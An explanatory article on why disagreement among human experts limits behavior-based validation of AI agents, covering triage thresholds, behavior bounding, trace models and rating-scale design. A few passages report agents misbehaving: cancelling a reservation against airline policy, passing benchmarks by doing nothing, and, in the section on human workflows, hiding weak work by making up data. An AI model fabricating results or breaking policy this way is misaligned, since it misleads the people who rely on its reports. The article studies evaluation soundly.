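# Disagreement among human experts as a limit on behavior-based validation of AI agents

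## What validating an agent against experts involves

Behavior-based validation means judging whether an AI agent is fit for use from what it does in tests, without inspecting its internals. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions toward a goal, such as canceling a flight, ranking hospitals for a drug trial, or telling a patient to go to an emergency department. Validators put the agent in test situations and compare its actions with what human experts did in the same situations or say is acceptable. Experts often disagree, which limits what this comparison can show, because an agent can match one competent expert and fail against another on the same case.

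Inspecting an agent's internals is, for now, a weak alternative to testing its behavior. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) write that practically all useful assessments of AI systems are behavioral, because researchers do not yet understand the models' internals well enough to evaluate safety from them. They also warn that a language model's answer to a short description of a situation may be a poor guide to what an agent with the same model does with tools and a stream of messy, real input. The evidence has to come from the agent acting in conditions close to those of its use.

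### Why experts serve as the standard

In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever determines whether a program's run was correct. The oracle for a sorting program is trivial, but many tasks that people now give to agents have no oracle.

Developers compare agents with experts partly because no complete specification of correct behavior exists. Guidelines for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), for example, cover the typical presentations and leave a good deal to the clinician's judgment. Outcomes can also come too late for a test that has to finish before release. A patient whom the agent keeps at home may have a heart attack three weeks later. Even a known outcome is weak evidence in a single case, because out of a hundred patients with a 7% risk, about 93 will be fine at home whether or not staying there was the right call.

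Experts were validating models of human behavior long before language models existed. *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* (Goerger, 2003) reviewed the validation of simulated soldiers and found that the most common method was to have a subject matter expert run the model through a scenario and judge whether its behavior looked realistic. Validators relied on experts because even simple human behavior involves too many possible actions to examine them all, and because models with random elements do not behave the same way every time. Both reasons also apply to AI agents today. Goerger also noted that the experts' own biases carry over into the result. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, similarly includes structured adjudication by subject matter experts for cases where no gold standard exists.

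Disagreement among experts is a smaller problem for tasks whose outcome a program can check. In tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the agent works for an airline or a shop, and each task comes with a "gold" state that the company's database should be in at the end. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes an agent that politely cancels a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy does not allow anyone to cancel it. The agent fails because the final database differs from the gold state, regardless of what anyone thinks of the conversation. Even so, somebody had to write the policy and the gold state, and a correct final state can hide a wrong step. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, which found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data violated policy even when the final state matched. Caban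 (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. A company that deploys such an agent also has no gold state for new customers' requests, so it needs someone's judgment again after release.

### Demonstrators, annotators and raters

An expert can supply the standard in three ways. A demonstrator performs the task while someone records it. An annotator labels a case with the right answer, usually before the agent has seen it. A rater scores what the agent did. One expert may do all three in the same project, but disagreement arises differently in each role and shows up differently in the data.

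Experts who demonstrate a task disagree when they act differently in similar situations. *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification of patients* covers 137,881 emergency patients with a possible heart attack. A blood test placed 60,707 of them in the low-risk group. Hospitals discharged between 26.8% and 93.5% of their low-risk patients straight from the emergency department. If an agent copied one of the two hospitals at these extremes, its decisions would look either too cautious or reckless by the standards of the other. Some of that spread may reflect differences in patients or local rules rather than in views of acceptable risk, and a record of actions doesn't include the reasons for them.

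Disagreement among expert annotators tends to disappear from the final labels. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians independently assigned an urgency level to 657 cases, without seeing the nurse's level or any model's. They disagreed on 155 cases (23.6%), then met to discuss them and settled each by majority vote, which left one label per case. An agent tested against these labels can be marked wrong for an answer that one of the three physicians gave at first.

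When experts rate an agent's output, their disagreements directly affect its score. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts scored AI replies to people with mental health problems after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. On one criterion, boundaries, one expert still gave a 2 to 92% of the replies while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. The experts' comments suggested that they held different clinical philosophies about what an AI must disclaim, and gave no sign that anyone had misread the instructions. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared two set-ups of AI agents on a lung cancer research task. The difference in expert scores between the set-ups was smaller than the average gap between two experts scoring the same output, so the scores are weak evidence that either set-up is better.

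### Three doctors and a patient at 7%

Suppose an agent decides which patients with chest pain to send to emergency care, and three experienced doctors can supply the standard for judging its decisions. For simplicity, assume all three estimate a patient's risk of a serious heart event identically. Doctor A sends a patient when the estimated risk is 2% or more, Doctor B at 5% or more, and Doctor C at 10% or more.

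| Estimated risk | Doctor A (2%) | Doctor B (5%) | Doctor C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | home | home | home |
| 3% | send | home | home |
| 7% | send | send | home |
| 12% | send | send | send |

Suppose the agent sends the patient at 7%. It passes if Doctor A or Doctor B supplied the reference and fails if Doctor C did, even though the patient and the agent are the same in each test. If the agent had kept the patient at home, the results would have flipped, so no action would satisfy all three doctors. An agent that copied Doctor B perfectly would still contradict Doctor A on every patient from 2% up to 5%, and Doctor C on every patient from 5% up to 10%. Its score would depend on how many patients in the test fell in those bands.

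The thresholds are invented, but the form of the rule follows a model of medical decisions by Pauker and Kassirer, which Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023) used in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* to interpret interviews with German primary care physicians. *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds* separates two parts of any referral decision, the doctor's assessment of the patient and the threshold at which the harms and benefits of acting balance. If *p* is the risk, *L* is the harm prevented by sending a patient in real danger, and *c* is the harm of a needless trip, then sending is worthwhile when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, so the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *L*). Doctor A's 2% threshold therefore implies that one missed emergency is 49 times as bad as one needless trip. The ratio is 19 for Doctor B and 9 for Doctor C. Data on thousands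 of patients could show whether 7% was the right estimate for this one, but not which of the three ratios is right.

Real thresholds are further apart than these. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, asked 509 people at an emergency medicine conference what risk of missing a major heart event within 30 days they would accept when discharging a patient. The figures are lower than in the example because this decision comes after tests. Seventy-two respondents chose 0.01%, or one patient in 10,000, 169 chose 0.1%, 148 chose 1% or 2%, and two chose 4%. They were volunteers from a conference audience, so the exact shares may not match those in the profession, but sampling is unlikely to explain a 400-fold range. The American College of Emergency Physicians named 1 to 2% as acceptable in 2018, after the survey,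 but this guideline did not obviously bring agreement. When Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the question in 2021, half of their 126 respondents still chose 0.1% or less, and 31% chose a figure in the guideline's range.

Some of this disagreement comes from personal history. One physician whom Winkler and colleagues interviewed had seen a nurse whose back pain turned out to be a fatal heart attack, and has since sent patients to hospital on the slightest suspicion. Another had lost an 82-year-old patient after bypass surgery and prefers to wait and see. Both could serve on an expert panel, and it isn't obvious that either should be excluded.

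### What the test passes, and what it gets wrong

The *reference behavior* is the single action, answer or trajectory that a test treats as correct. If Doctor B wrote the test, the reference behavior for the patient at 7% is "send". The *behavioral envelope* is the set of behaviors consistent with what the experts did or accepted. The three doctors' envelope contains only "home" at 1%, both "home" and "send" from 2% up to 10%, and only "send" at 12%. "Envelope" is not a standard term, although researchers have built similar objects from demonstrations, for instance under the name "behavior bounding".

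An *acceptance region* is the set of behaviors that pass a test, whatever rule the test uses. It may or may not match the envelope. For example, a validator who goes by majority vote passes only "send" at 7%, even though the envelope also contains "home". The experts determine the envelope, but someone has to choose the acceptance region and defend that choice.

The choice of which answers count as correct can change an agent's score substantially. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested an AI triage tool on 10,030 emergency cases with a five-level urgency scale. The tool matched the reference level exactly in 57.5% of cases. Also accepting answers one level more urgent raised its score to 86.1%.

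In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign levels of urgency to 60 written cases. They assigned a single correct level to 30 cases and two adjacent levels to the other 30, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg, because both levels were clinically reasonable. On the cases with two accepted levels, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, chose the less urgent one 60.8% of the time. These answers counted as correct, but they would all have been marked wrong if the test had accepted only the more urgent level.

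Tests make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* means passing behavior that should fail, and *false rejection* means failing behavior that should pass. In triage, these are easy to confuse with the agent's own errors, undertriage (too little urgency) and overtriage (too much). Almost all of the overtriage that Heerschap and colleagues measured was by a single level, which their wider rule passes. Passing it is a false acceptance if a crowded emergency department cannot handle the extra patients, but if the department can, failing it under the exact-match rule is a false rejection. Counting either kind of error requires knowing what should pass, and the doctors disagree about that for the patient at 7%.

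*Reliability* is how closely repeated or parallel judgments of the same thing agree, which statisticians usually express with an agreement coefficient. *Validity* is how well a judgment captures what it is meant to capture. Judgments can have either one without the other. Im had a language model judge the customer service episodes twice, and it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. Yet of 11 episodes in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as the cancelled reservation, the judge passed 10 or 11, depending on the version. Caban points out more generally that a panel can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing if its evidence is distorted.

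The three doctors show the reverse case. Each is perfectly reliable alone, but their thresholds for the same patient range from 2% to Doctor C's 10%. This disagreement is not a sign of careless work, and asking the doctors again would not resolve it because each would give the same answer tomorrow. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts is part of what evaluators need to understand, and more than a data-cleaning problem.

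Whoever approves the triage agent therefore needs answers to two questions. First, what can a test certify about an agent when the experts behind the test would judge one another to have failed it? Second, should the test require a single reference behavior for the patient at 7%, or should it accept a range of behaviors, and if so, who sets the limits of that range?

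## Building an envelope from expert demonstrations

The most direct way to build a behavioral envelope is to record experts at work and generalize from the recordings. Some generalization is necessary because no agent will repeat an expert's session step for step, so an envelope containing only the recorded sessions would fail every agent. Wallace and Laird (2003) proposed a method for this in *Behavior Bounding*, and Wallace (2009) worked out the theory and tested it in a longer paper with the same main title. They had in mind agents built from hand-written rules, such as simulated pilots that fill empty seats in a military exercise. Such a pilot has to fly the mission the way an expert would, not just shoot down the enemy plane, so that the trainees get the same practice as in an all-human team.

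### From traces to a goal tree

Behavior bounding starts from traces, which are sequences of records that each hold the state of the environment, the actor's current goals and the action the actor takes. Software can log states and actions, but nobody can observe a goal, so the expert has to state each goal aloud during the task or just after it. Experts can disagree even at this stage, since two pilots who make the same turn may name different goals for it.

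The algorithm turns the first trace into a tree with goals on the inner nodes and actions on the leaves. In Wallace's example, the goal Fly-Mission contains the goals Achieve-Waypoint and Return-to-Base, and Achieve-Waypoint contains the actions Set-Altitude, Compute-Heading and Set-Heading. After one trace, the tree is as strict as it can be. Achieve-Waypoint is an And node, which means the actor has to perform all of its children. The three actions have a fixed order, and the altitude has to be 30,000.

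Each additional trace either fits the existing tree or makes it accept more action sequences. The table shows how many sequences the tree accepts for Achieve-Waypoint after each of three traces, assuming that no action occurs twice in a sequence.

| Trace | Change to the tree | Sequences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Set-Altitude, Compute-Heading, Set-Heading | Creates an And node with a fixed order | 1 |
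| Compute-Heading, Set-Altitude, Set-Heading | Drops the order between Set-Altitude and Compute-Heading | 2 |
| Set-Heading alone | Turns the And node into an Or node | 9 |

An Or node means the actor does not always need every child. The tree doesn't record which children the pilot left out together, so it now accepts any selection of the three actions that respects the remaining order. The pilot never flew six of the nine sequences the tree accepts, and four of those six don't include setting a heading.

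The algorithm loosens the limits on numbers in a similar way. If a later trace sets the altitude to 20,000, the tree accepts everything from 20,000 to 30,000. For a non-numeric parameter, such as a waypoint name, the algorithm adds the new value to a list.

Wallace's simpler alternative was to keep the traces as plain sequences and count how many edits would turn the agent's sequence into the closest expert one. This comparison uses only behavior the expert showed. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so in a complex task most acceptable behavior will be missing from the recordings and will look like an error.

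### Two boundaries and three regions

The method validates an agent by building a second tree from the agent's traces and comparing it with the expert's. The expert's tree, with all its constraints, is the *upper boundary node*. The *lower boundary node* is the expert's tree without its And and Or labels, orderings and ranges, so it records only which subgoals and actions belong under which goals.

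The two nodes divide possible behavior into three regions. If the agent's tree is at least as strict as the upper boundary, Wallace treats the behavior as very likely correct. If the tree fits the lower boundary but violates a constraint of the upper one, for example because the agent flew at 15,000, the behavior is probably incorrect, and the method reports the difference for a person to check. If the agent pursues a subgoal under a goal under which the expert never pursued it, Wallace classifies the behavior as known to be incorrect.

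Even the lower boundary excludes a great deal of behavior. If 16 actions are arranged in a tree that branches in two at each of four levels, only about one in 640 million orderings completes each goal before starting the next. But "known to be incorrect" is a strong phrase when the comparison shows only that one expert did not organize the task this way. Wallace acknowledges assuming that developers can get the goal structure right more easily than the constraints. If a second expert divided up the task differently, some of the known errors would count as acceptable behavior.

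The evaluation could not test this, because it used a software agent in place of a human expert. Wallace made flawed copies of the agent by changing its rules at random, then catalogued every error in their traces by hand. Using a software expert was reasonable because Wallace could inspect its rules and say exactly where a copy departed from them. In a simple grid world, behavior bounding matched or beat the sequence comparisons in six of seven sets of experiments. In a harder environment, built on the 3-D game Unreal, it found no errors in two of six sets. In the other four, about one in five of the differences it reported was a real error.

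Wallace also gave five programmers one flawed agent to debug with the method's report and another without it. They located the errors significantly faster with the report. This is decent evidence that behavior bounding helps developers find bugs when everyone agrees on the correct behavior. The test does not show that a tree built from human experts sets the right boundaries on acceptable behavior, because its only expert was a program with exactly four ways of doing the task.

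### What the number of traces guarantees

Wallace gives a formula for how many traces the method needs:

*m* ≥ (1/ε) × [(*N*² + *N*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]

Here *m* is the number of traces, *N* the number of goals in the tree (counting actions as the lowest goals), ε the error the validator will tolerate, and δ the accepted chance that the error exceeds ε.

The formula comes from counting trees. Each node is either And or Or, and it either precedes or doesn't precede every other node, so there are at most 2 to the power *N*² + *N* different trees. A tree with an error above ε fits *m* random traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than *e*^(−ε*m*). Multiplying by the number of trees gives an upper bound on the chance that any such tree fits all the traces. Setting that bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

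For 10 goals, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the bracket is 110 × 0.693 + 3.0, or about 79.2. Dividing by 0.05 gives about 1,585 traces. The same calculation gives about 27,500 traces for the Unreal environment's 44-node tree. These are worst cases, because the method records only orderings between children of the same goal. Counting just those orderings lowers the requirement for the six-node flying example from about 640 traces to about 250, which is still far more than most projects could ask of a senior pilot or doctor.

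The formula also doesn't cover the ranges, of which there are infinitely many, but a separate argument does. If an expert's flights are all drawn from the same kind of situation, the next flight is no more likely than any earlier one to have the highest or lowest value of a given parameter. The chance that its value falls outside the range of the first *m* flights is therefore at most 2/(*m* + 1), which is 5% after 39 flights. With ten such parameters, the chance that at least one falls outside its range could be as high as 50%.

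The theorem behind the formula defines the error ε over the same kind of cases that the learner trained on. In behavior bounding, every training case is a trace of the expert doing the task correctly, so an error of 5% means that at most 5% of the expert's future sessions would fall outside the envelope. The formula therefore limits false rejection of expert-like behavior. Because the sample contains no bad behavior, the formula does not limit false acceptance, and an envelope that accepted everything would meet the same guarantee without any traces.

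This is a general difficulty in learning from good examples alone. As Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, such examples show what must be inside the true set but give no information about what lies outside it. A cautious learner can accept only what is common to all the candidate sets that contain every example, which is called the closure of the examples. If the true set is one of the candidates, the closure lies inside it, so the learner never accepts anything bad. Behavior bounding resembles this rule, since each trace loosens the tree only where it has to.

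The protection depends on the true set being among the candidates, which it wasn't in Wallace's seventh set of experiments in the grid world. The expert sometimes pursued two subgoals in the order A, B, A and sometimes in the order A, B, but never just B, A. The tree has only one node for A, and the traces contained A both before and after B, so the algorithm dropped the ordering and a flawed agent that did B, A passed. More traces would not have helped, because no tree of this form can describe what the expert did.

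Researchers now build similar models from the traces of language-model agents, and the same gap appears. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, start with a tree that accepts exactly the recorded sequences, then merge all the points that follow the same activity. Suppose a coding agent searches, edits, searches again and executes. Merging the two searches creates a loop, so the model accepts any number of edits. It also accepts a search followed directly by execution. Merging increases the share of new traces the models can replay from very few to nearly all.

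A high replay score is weak evidence that the behavior was good. Cho and colleagues trained on failed runs as well as successful ones, and on the tau2-bench customer service tasks a single model perfectly replayed the traces of four different language models. In a separate test, on the datasets they checked, the models rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones. That rules out a "flower model", the process-mining term for a model so loose that it allows almost any order. But shuffled traces are easy to reject, and a plausible mistake by a competent agent would be a harder test. Features based on how often agents took each path predicted failure well on some datasets, but an envelope discards this information because it records only whether a behavior occurred.

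### Adding a second expert

Adding traces from a second expert can enlarge the envelope but never shrink it, because the algorithm has no step that restores an ordering, narrows a range or turns an Or node back into an And node. The combined envelope contains everything in either expert's envelope, and usually more. If one pilot always flies at 20,000 feet and another always at 30,000, the combined envelope includes 25,000 feet, an altitude neither has flown and both might consider dangerous.

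The extra behavior can be worse than anything either expert would do. Doctor A sends the patient with a 7% risk to the emergency department and arranges no follow-up, because the hospital will take over. Doctor C keeps the patient at home and books a phone call for the next morning. Behavior bounding would treat the destination and the follow-up as separate goals, each with two accepted options. It would then pass an agent that keeps the patient at home and books no call. Doctor A would object to keeping the patient at home, and Doctor C would object to the lack of a call.

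Wallace presents the independence of goals as a strength, and it can be one for a single expert. Suppose a task has two goals and the expert has four ways of achieving each, giving 16 combinations. A method that stores whole sequences needs 16 observations to cover them. Behavior bounding needs only four, as long as each way of achieving each goal appears once. But suppose two of those four observations came from one expert and two from another. Of the 12 combinations that nobody demonstrated, eight pair one expert's way of achieving the first goal with the other's way of achieving the second. If each expert keeps to their own methods, neither would perform any of these eight.

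The number of mixtures rises quickly. If five experts each have their own fixed method for each of four goals, they demonstrate five combinations, but the envelope accepts 625. Some of the other 620 will be harmless, and a few may be better than what the experts do, but we can't tell which from the traces.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of behavior in video games, argues that human-like behavior is not convex and forms overlapping, partly conflicting regions. In a convex set, everything between two members is also a member. Using a range to validate altitude relies on this property, because it treats every altitude between two acceptable ones as acceptable. The study suggests defining clearly unhuman behavior instead, since that is often easier to identify. For a validator, this would mean asking experts for examples of what they would reject, which would also supply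 the negative cases that demonstrations lack.

Robotics researchers have tried to avoid conflicting demonstrations by choosing compatible ones. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) measured how compatible a new person's demonstrations were with what a robot had already learned, and gave people feedback to make their demonstrations more compatible. Five such demonstrations raised the robot's success rate by up to 25 percentage points. Selecting demonstrations this way makes sense for training, where the robot needs one method that works, but it is risky for validation because it excludes experts who use different methods that may be just as good.

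A validator can avoid most mixtures by building a separate tree for each expert and deciding later how to combine the trees. However, the trace requirement then applies to each expert separately. Separate trees also don't remove mixtures within one expert's work, as the nine ways of reaching a waypoint show.

### Using the difference between people as a yardstick

An envelope must classify every behavior as inside or outside it. A statistical comparison can avoid this by testing whether the agent differs from the experts more than the experts differ from one another.

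*Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (Colbert and Saeedi, 2022) describes an early version of this approach in video games. Two people and two artificial agents collected tokens in the same 40 mazes. One agent had learned by trial and error, and the other used a built-in map of the maze and always went to the nearest token. The researchers cut each recorded path into fragments of a fixed number of time steps and shifted every fragment to the same starting point, which gave them a collection of movement shapes for each player. They measured the distance between two players' collections and compared it with the distances they got after mixing the two collections together. On their main setting, the score would be about 90% for two identical players and 0% for players with nothing in common.

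The map-following agent scored 0% against the humans at every fragment length, although it collected all the tokens and needed fewer steps than either person. It would have scored well on a test of results alone. With fragments of 4 or 8 steps, the learning agent scored 74 to 75% against the humans, while the two humans scored only 69 to 70% against each other. With 16 steps, the agent scored 74.7% and the humans 79.4%. With 32 steps, the two scores were about a point apart.

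Colbert and Saeedi compared the agent with both people's recordings pooled together, but compared each person only with the other. On this measure of distance, a pool made of equal parts of two players lies halfway between them, so either person would also have been closer to the pool than to the other person. The results at short lengths therefore don't show that the agent was more human than the humans. Comparing the agent with each person separately would be fairer. With only two people, there is also just one human-to-human difference, and no way to tell whether it is typical.

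Their second experiment shows another way to mismeasure human differences. It used 100 recordings from an anonymous group of players, so the researchers couldn't tell the players apart. They split the recordings at random into two halves and compared the halves, which scored about 90%, or practically identical. The two best-known agents from that dataset scored about 20% and 9%, in the same order as human judges had ranked them. The ranking is useful, but the 90% doesn't measure how far people differ, because random halves of a group contain roughly the same mixture of styles and the differences between individuals cancel out. A single competent player might well score below 90% against the group. Validators who want to use human differences as a baseline therefore need to record which expert produced which trace.

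### How the level of description changes the verdict

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a better basis for comparison, with eight sighted and eight blind people who each did the same 30 computer tasks. The researchers described every trace at four levels. *Operations* are clicks and key presses. *Functions* are what these do in the interface, such as selecting or typing. *Methods* are short procedures, such as formatting a paragraph. *Goals* are outcomes, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF. At each level, they compared pairs of traces on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how often runs of one to three labels occurred in each.

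The table shows the average similarity between two sighted users, and between a sighted user and an agent that used a mouse and keyboard. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Level | Two sighted users | Sighted user and agent | Agent relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.2 | 42.8 | 50% |
| Functions | 72.1 | 51.1 | 71% |
| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 | 96% |
| Goals | 77.5 | 77.5 | 100% |

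On the same tasks, the same agent's operations are clearly unlike people's, while its goals are practically indistinguishable from theirs. If a validator required the agent to be at least 90% as similar to people as people are to one another, the agent would fail on the first two levels and pass on the last two.

The right level depends on what the agent is for. If it exports spreadsheets for an office, it hardly matters whether it clicks a menu or presses a shortcut. If a company uses it to simulate customers and find out where a website confuses them, the clicks and detours are what the company needs to study. The choice of level also affects who counts as a typical expert. The similarity score between sighted and blind users was 33.2 for operations, because blind users worked entirely from the keyboard, but 72.5 for methods. An envelope of operations built from both groups would have two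 separate parts with many mixtures between them.

Higher levels make agents look more human partly because they make everyone look more alike. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of 18 people and agents had produced a trace. It was right 43.3% of the time with functions and 13.0% with methods, compared with 5.6% by chance. For the agents alone, accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 20.0%. Some of the similarity at the level of methods therefore comes from lost detail. The method labels are also imperfect. A language model assigned them, and they matched human annotators' labels for about 80% of actions. Most mismatches were over where one method ended and the next began. The gap between 76.8 and 73.5 is too small to be strong evidence either way.

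The measure of similarity matters as well as the level. When the researchers compared how much time and how many actions went into each method, two sighted users scored 78.1 and a user and the agent scored 68.5, a wider gap than the one for patterns. The agents also left things out. In 96.7% of its traces, the mouse-and-keyboard agent ended with the goal that was most common among people doing the same task, but it pursued only 45 distinct goals across all tasks, while the sighted users pursued 86. It often skipped side goals such as looking for help or closing extra windows. A goal tree would have trouble catching such omissions, because a step becomes optional if even one expert skipped it once.

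An agent can also follow a human-like workflow and still do poor work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents' workflows showed promising alignment with the human ones, although the agents wrote code even for visual design tasks that people did by hand in the interface. But the agents' work was of lower quality, and they often hid its shortcomings by making up data. Comparing workflows can miss this, because a step described as "analyze the data" could be an honest analysis or a fabricated one.

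The level of description can also hide disagreement among the experts. If behavior is described as "send" or "home", Doctors A and C disagree about the patient with a 7% risk. If it is described as "estimate the risk, compare it with a threshold and explain the decision", they behave identically, and so would an agent that kept patients at home until their risk reached 40%.

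## Choosing the experts, the questions and the rating scale

Demonstrations show what experts did, but not which other behaviors they would have accepted or refused. A validator has to ask them, and their answers depend on the design of the panel as well as on the agent. *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, Darken and McGinnis, 2004) describes a US Army experiment in which the same simulated soldiers passed or failed depending on the rating scale alone.

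### Whom to recruit

Goerger's earlier review of combat models lists expertise and availability among the usual reasons for choosing an expert. The most available experts often already work with the developer. Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, advise that experts who helped build a model should not be its only judges, because they have a stake in the result. For a triage agent, these experts would include doctors who wrote its instructions or labeled its training cases.

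A panel also needs experts from different schools of practice. Hospitals differ widely in how many low-risk patients they discharge, so three doctors from one hospital could agree on nearly everything and represent only that hospital. A small panel recruited at random from the whole profession can still miss a school of practice. If one doctor in five shares Doctor C's 10% threshold, a random panel of three has a 51% chance (0.8³) of including none of them, and a panel of ten still has an 11% chance.

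Including one such doctor may not help much either. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that annotators whose experience matters most for a task can be rare on general crowdsourcing platforms, and that the majority then outvotes them. It seems better to list the main schools first and recruit at least two experts from each. With only one from each, a validator can't tell whether two experts disagree because of their schools or because of individual differences. A panel chosen this way does not mirror the profession, so a validator who wants to know what share of all doctors would accept an action has to weight the answers. Someone also has to decide which schools are defensible enough to include, and I know of no neutral way to do that.

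### Who rates which cases, and how often

The simplest arrangement is for every expert to rate every case, so that differences in strictness show up directly. With a rotating panel, Doctor A might rate Monday's patients and Doctor C Tuesday's. If Doctor A sends more patients to hospital, Doctor A may be more cautious, or Monday's patients may be sicker. However, rotation covers more cases for the same number of expert hours. A reasonable compromise is for all the experts to rate one shared set of cases and divide the rest among themselves.

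Collecting only one rating per case saves effort but makes the results less reliable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated rating tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and found that decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three helped more than any other change they tried.

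Experts should also rate some cases twice. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) cites evidence that annotators interpret and apply their guidelines differently as they work through a task. If Doctor B sends a patient at 7% on the first day and keeps an identical patient at home on the fifth, a disagreement between Doctors B and C on that case means much less. The two ratings must be far enough apart that the expert doesn't remember the first answer.

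### Wording, blinding and training

Experts sometimes disagree because they answer different questions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context to work out what the speaker meant, from vague ones, which depend on a poorly defined concept. "Is it right to keep this patient at home?" is both ambiguous and vague. It leaves out whether the nearest hospital is ten minutes or two hours away, and "right" could mean the best choice or just a defensible one.

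A validator can add the distance and define the word, but can't foresee every gap. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that even experts struggle to write rubrics that cover every edge case, and describes projects that found areas of high disagreement and asked the crowd workers to suggest guidelines for them. For an agent's test, a pilot round with a few experts can find where they disagree and collect their suggested guidelines.

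Where possible, raters should not know whether a person or an agent produced the behavior, or what the other raters thought of it. Goerger, Darken and McGinnis tested whether raters' beliefs about the source matter by telling some officers that they were watching live soldiers and others that they were watching a simulation. They report that this made no significant difference to how many officers showed a bias, but it did affect the accuracy of the officers' overall verdicts. Blinding is easy for a written triage recommendation and much harder for an agent with a recognizable style.

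Training matters most for getting experts to use the same definitions. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for eye damage from diabetes. Some referred patients for swelling if a fatty deposit lay within two disc diameters of the center of the retina, while the protocol set the limit at one. The researchers therefore had to exclude the independent grades for swelling from their analysis. A practice round would probably have revealed the mismatch.

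Training can also go too far. If the trainer taught Doctor C to send patients at 5%, the panel would agree more, but Doctor C's ratings would only repeat the trainer's opinion. Experts should learn what the question means but keep their own standard for answering it. Even a long session may not change that standard, as with the mental health experts who still disagreed after 90 minutes of calibration.

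### The scale in the Army experiment

The Army experiment involved 182 infantry officers, all lieutenants or captains with previous urban warfare experience. They watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defense in a model of a training village, then answered 159 questions on worksheets adapted from the Army's forms for evaluating real units. The questions ranged from ratings of small subtasks to four overall verdicts. Each officer used one of three scales: Go/No-Go, a five-point Likert scale (a row of ordered points), or a seven-point Likert scale.

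The researchers converted all the answers to a range from 0 to 1 and counted a mean of 0.667 or more as a pass. The table shows the means for the overall verdicts. The paper labels the two Likert scales inconsistently, so the table combines them.

| Overall verdict | Two Go/No-Go groups | Four Likert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' skills | 0.820 and 0.920 | 0.483 to 0.667 |
| Squad leaders' performance | 0.820 and 0.920 | 0.500 to 0.696 |
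| Predicted realism, soldiers | 0.780 and 0.920 | 0.442 to 0.600 |
| Predicted realism, squad leaders | 0.800 and 0.940 | 0.433 to 0.632 |

All eight Go/No-Go means passed, but only two of the 16 Likert means did. Each officer used only one scale, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. Still, the lowest Go/No-Go mean was higher than the highest Likert mean, which would be a surprising coincidence if the scale had no effect.

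Much of this gap could come from how the two means are calculated. A Go/No-Go mean is the share of officers who answered "Go", while a Likert mean is their average position on the scale. Suppose every officer thinks the soldiers did slightly better than borderline and would place them at 0.6 on the Likert scale. The Likert mean is then 0.6, and the soldiers fail. On the Go/No-Go scale, the same officers all answer "Go", so the mean is 1.0 and the soldiers pass. A pass mark therefore makes sense only for a particular scale, and the validator should set it before seeing any ratings.

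The best scale is less clear. Officers who used the Go/No-Go scale were more consistent and accurate in judging tasks, scenarios and overall performance, but one of the Likert scales did better for subtasks. However, the researchers measured accuracy against an answer key that depended on the scale. Go/No-Go answers also don't show how close a behavior was to the border between Go and No-Go, which matters when experts disagree about where that border is.

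Goerger and colleagues suggest describing the points of a Likert scale. Describing only the two ends leaves experts free to use their experience but keeps the middle imprecise, while describing every point makes borderline ratings easier to compare. For the triage agent, the middle point might be "I would not have done this, but I would not object if a colleague did."

### Removing biased raters

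Goerger and colleagues also looked for four patterns that they classified as bias.

| Bias | Pattern in the answers | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No clear verdict on at least 20% of the questions | 23 |
| Anchoring | Kept to the first verdict on over 90% of later questions, despite contrary evidence | 30 |
| Confirmation | Overall rating out of line with the ratings of the parts | 55 |
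| Contrast | Turned against the first opinion and discounted the evidence for it | 5 |

Ninety-seven officers, or 53%, showed at least one of these. When the researchers recalculated the mean for each of the four overall verdicts without them, for each of the six groups and for the whole panel, 27 of the 28 means rose. Six went from fail to pass, four of them for single groups and two for the whole panel.

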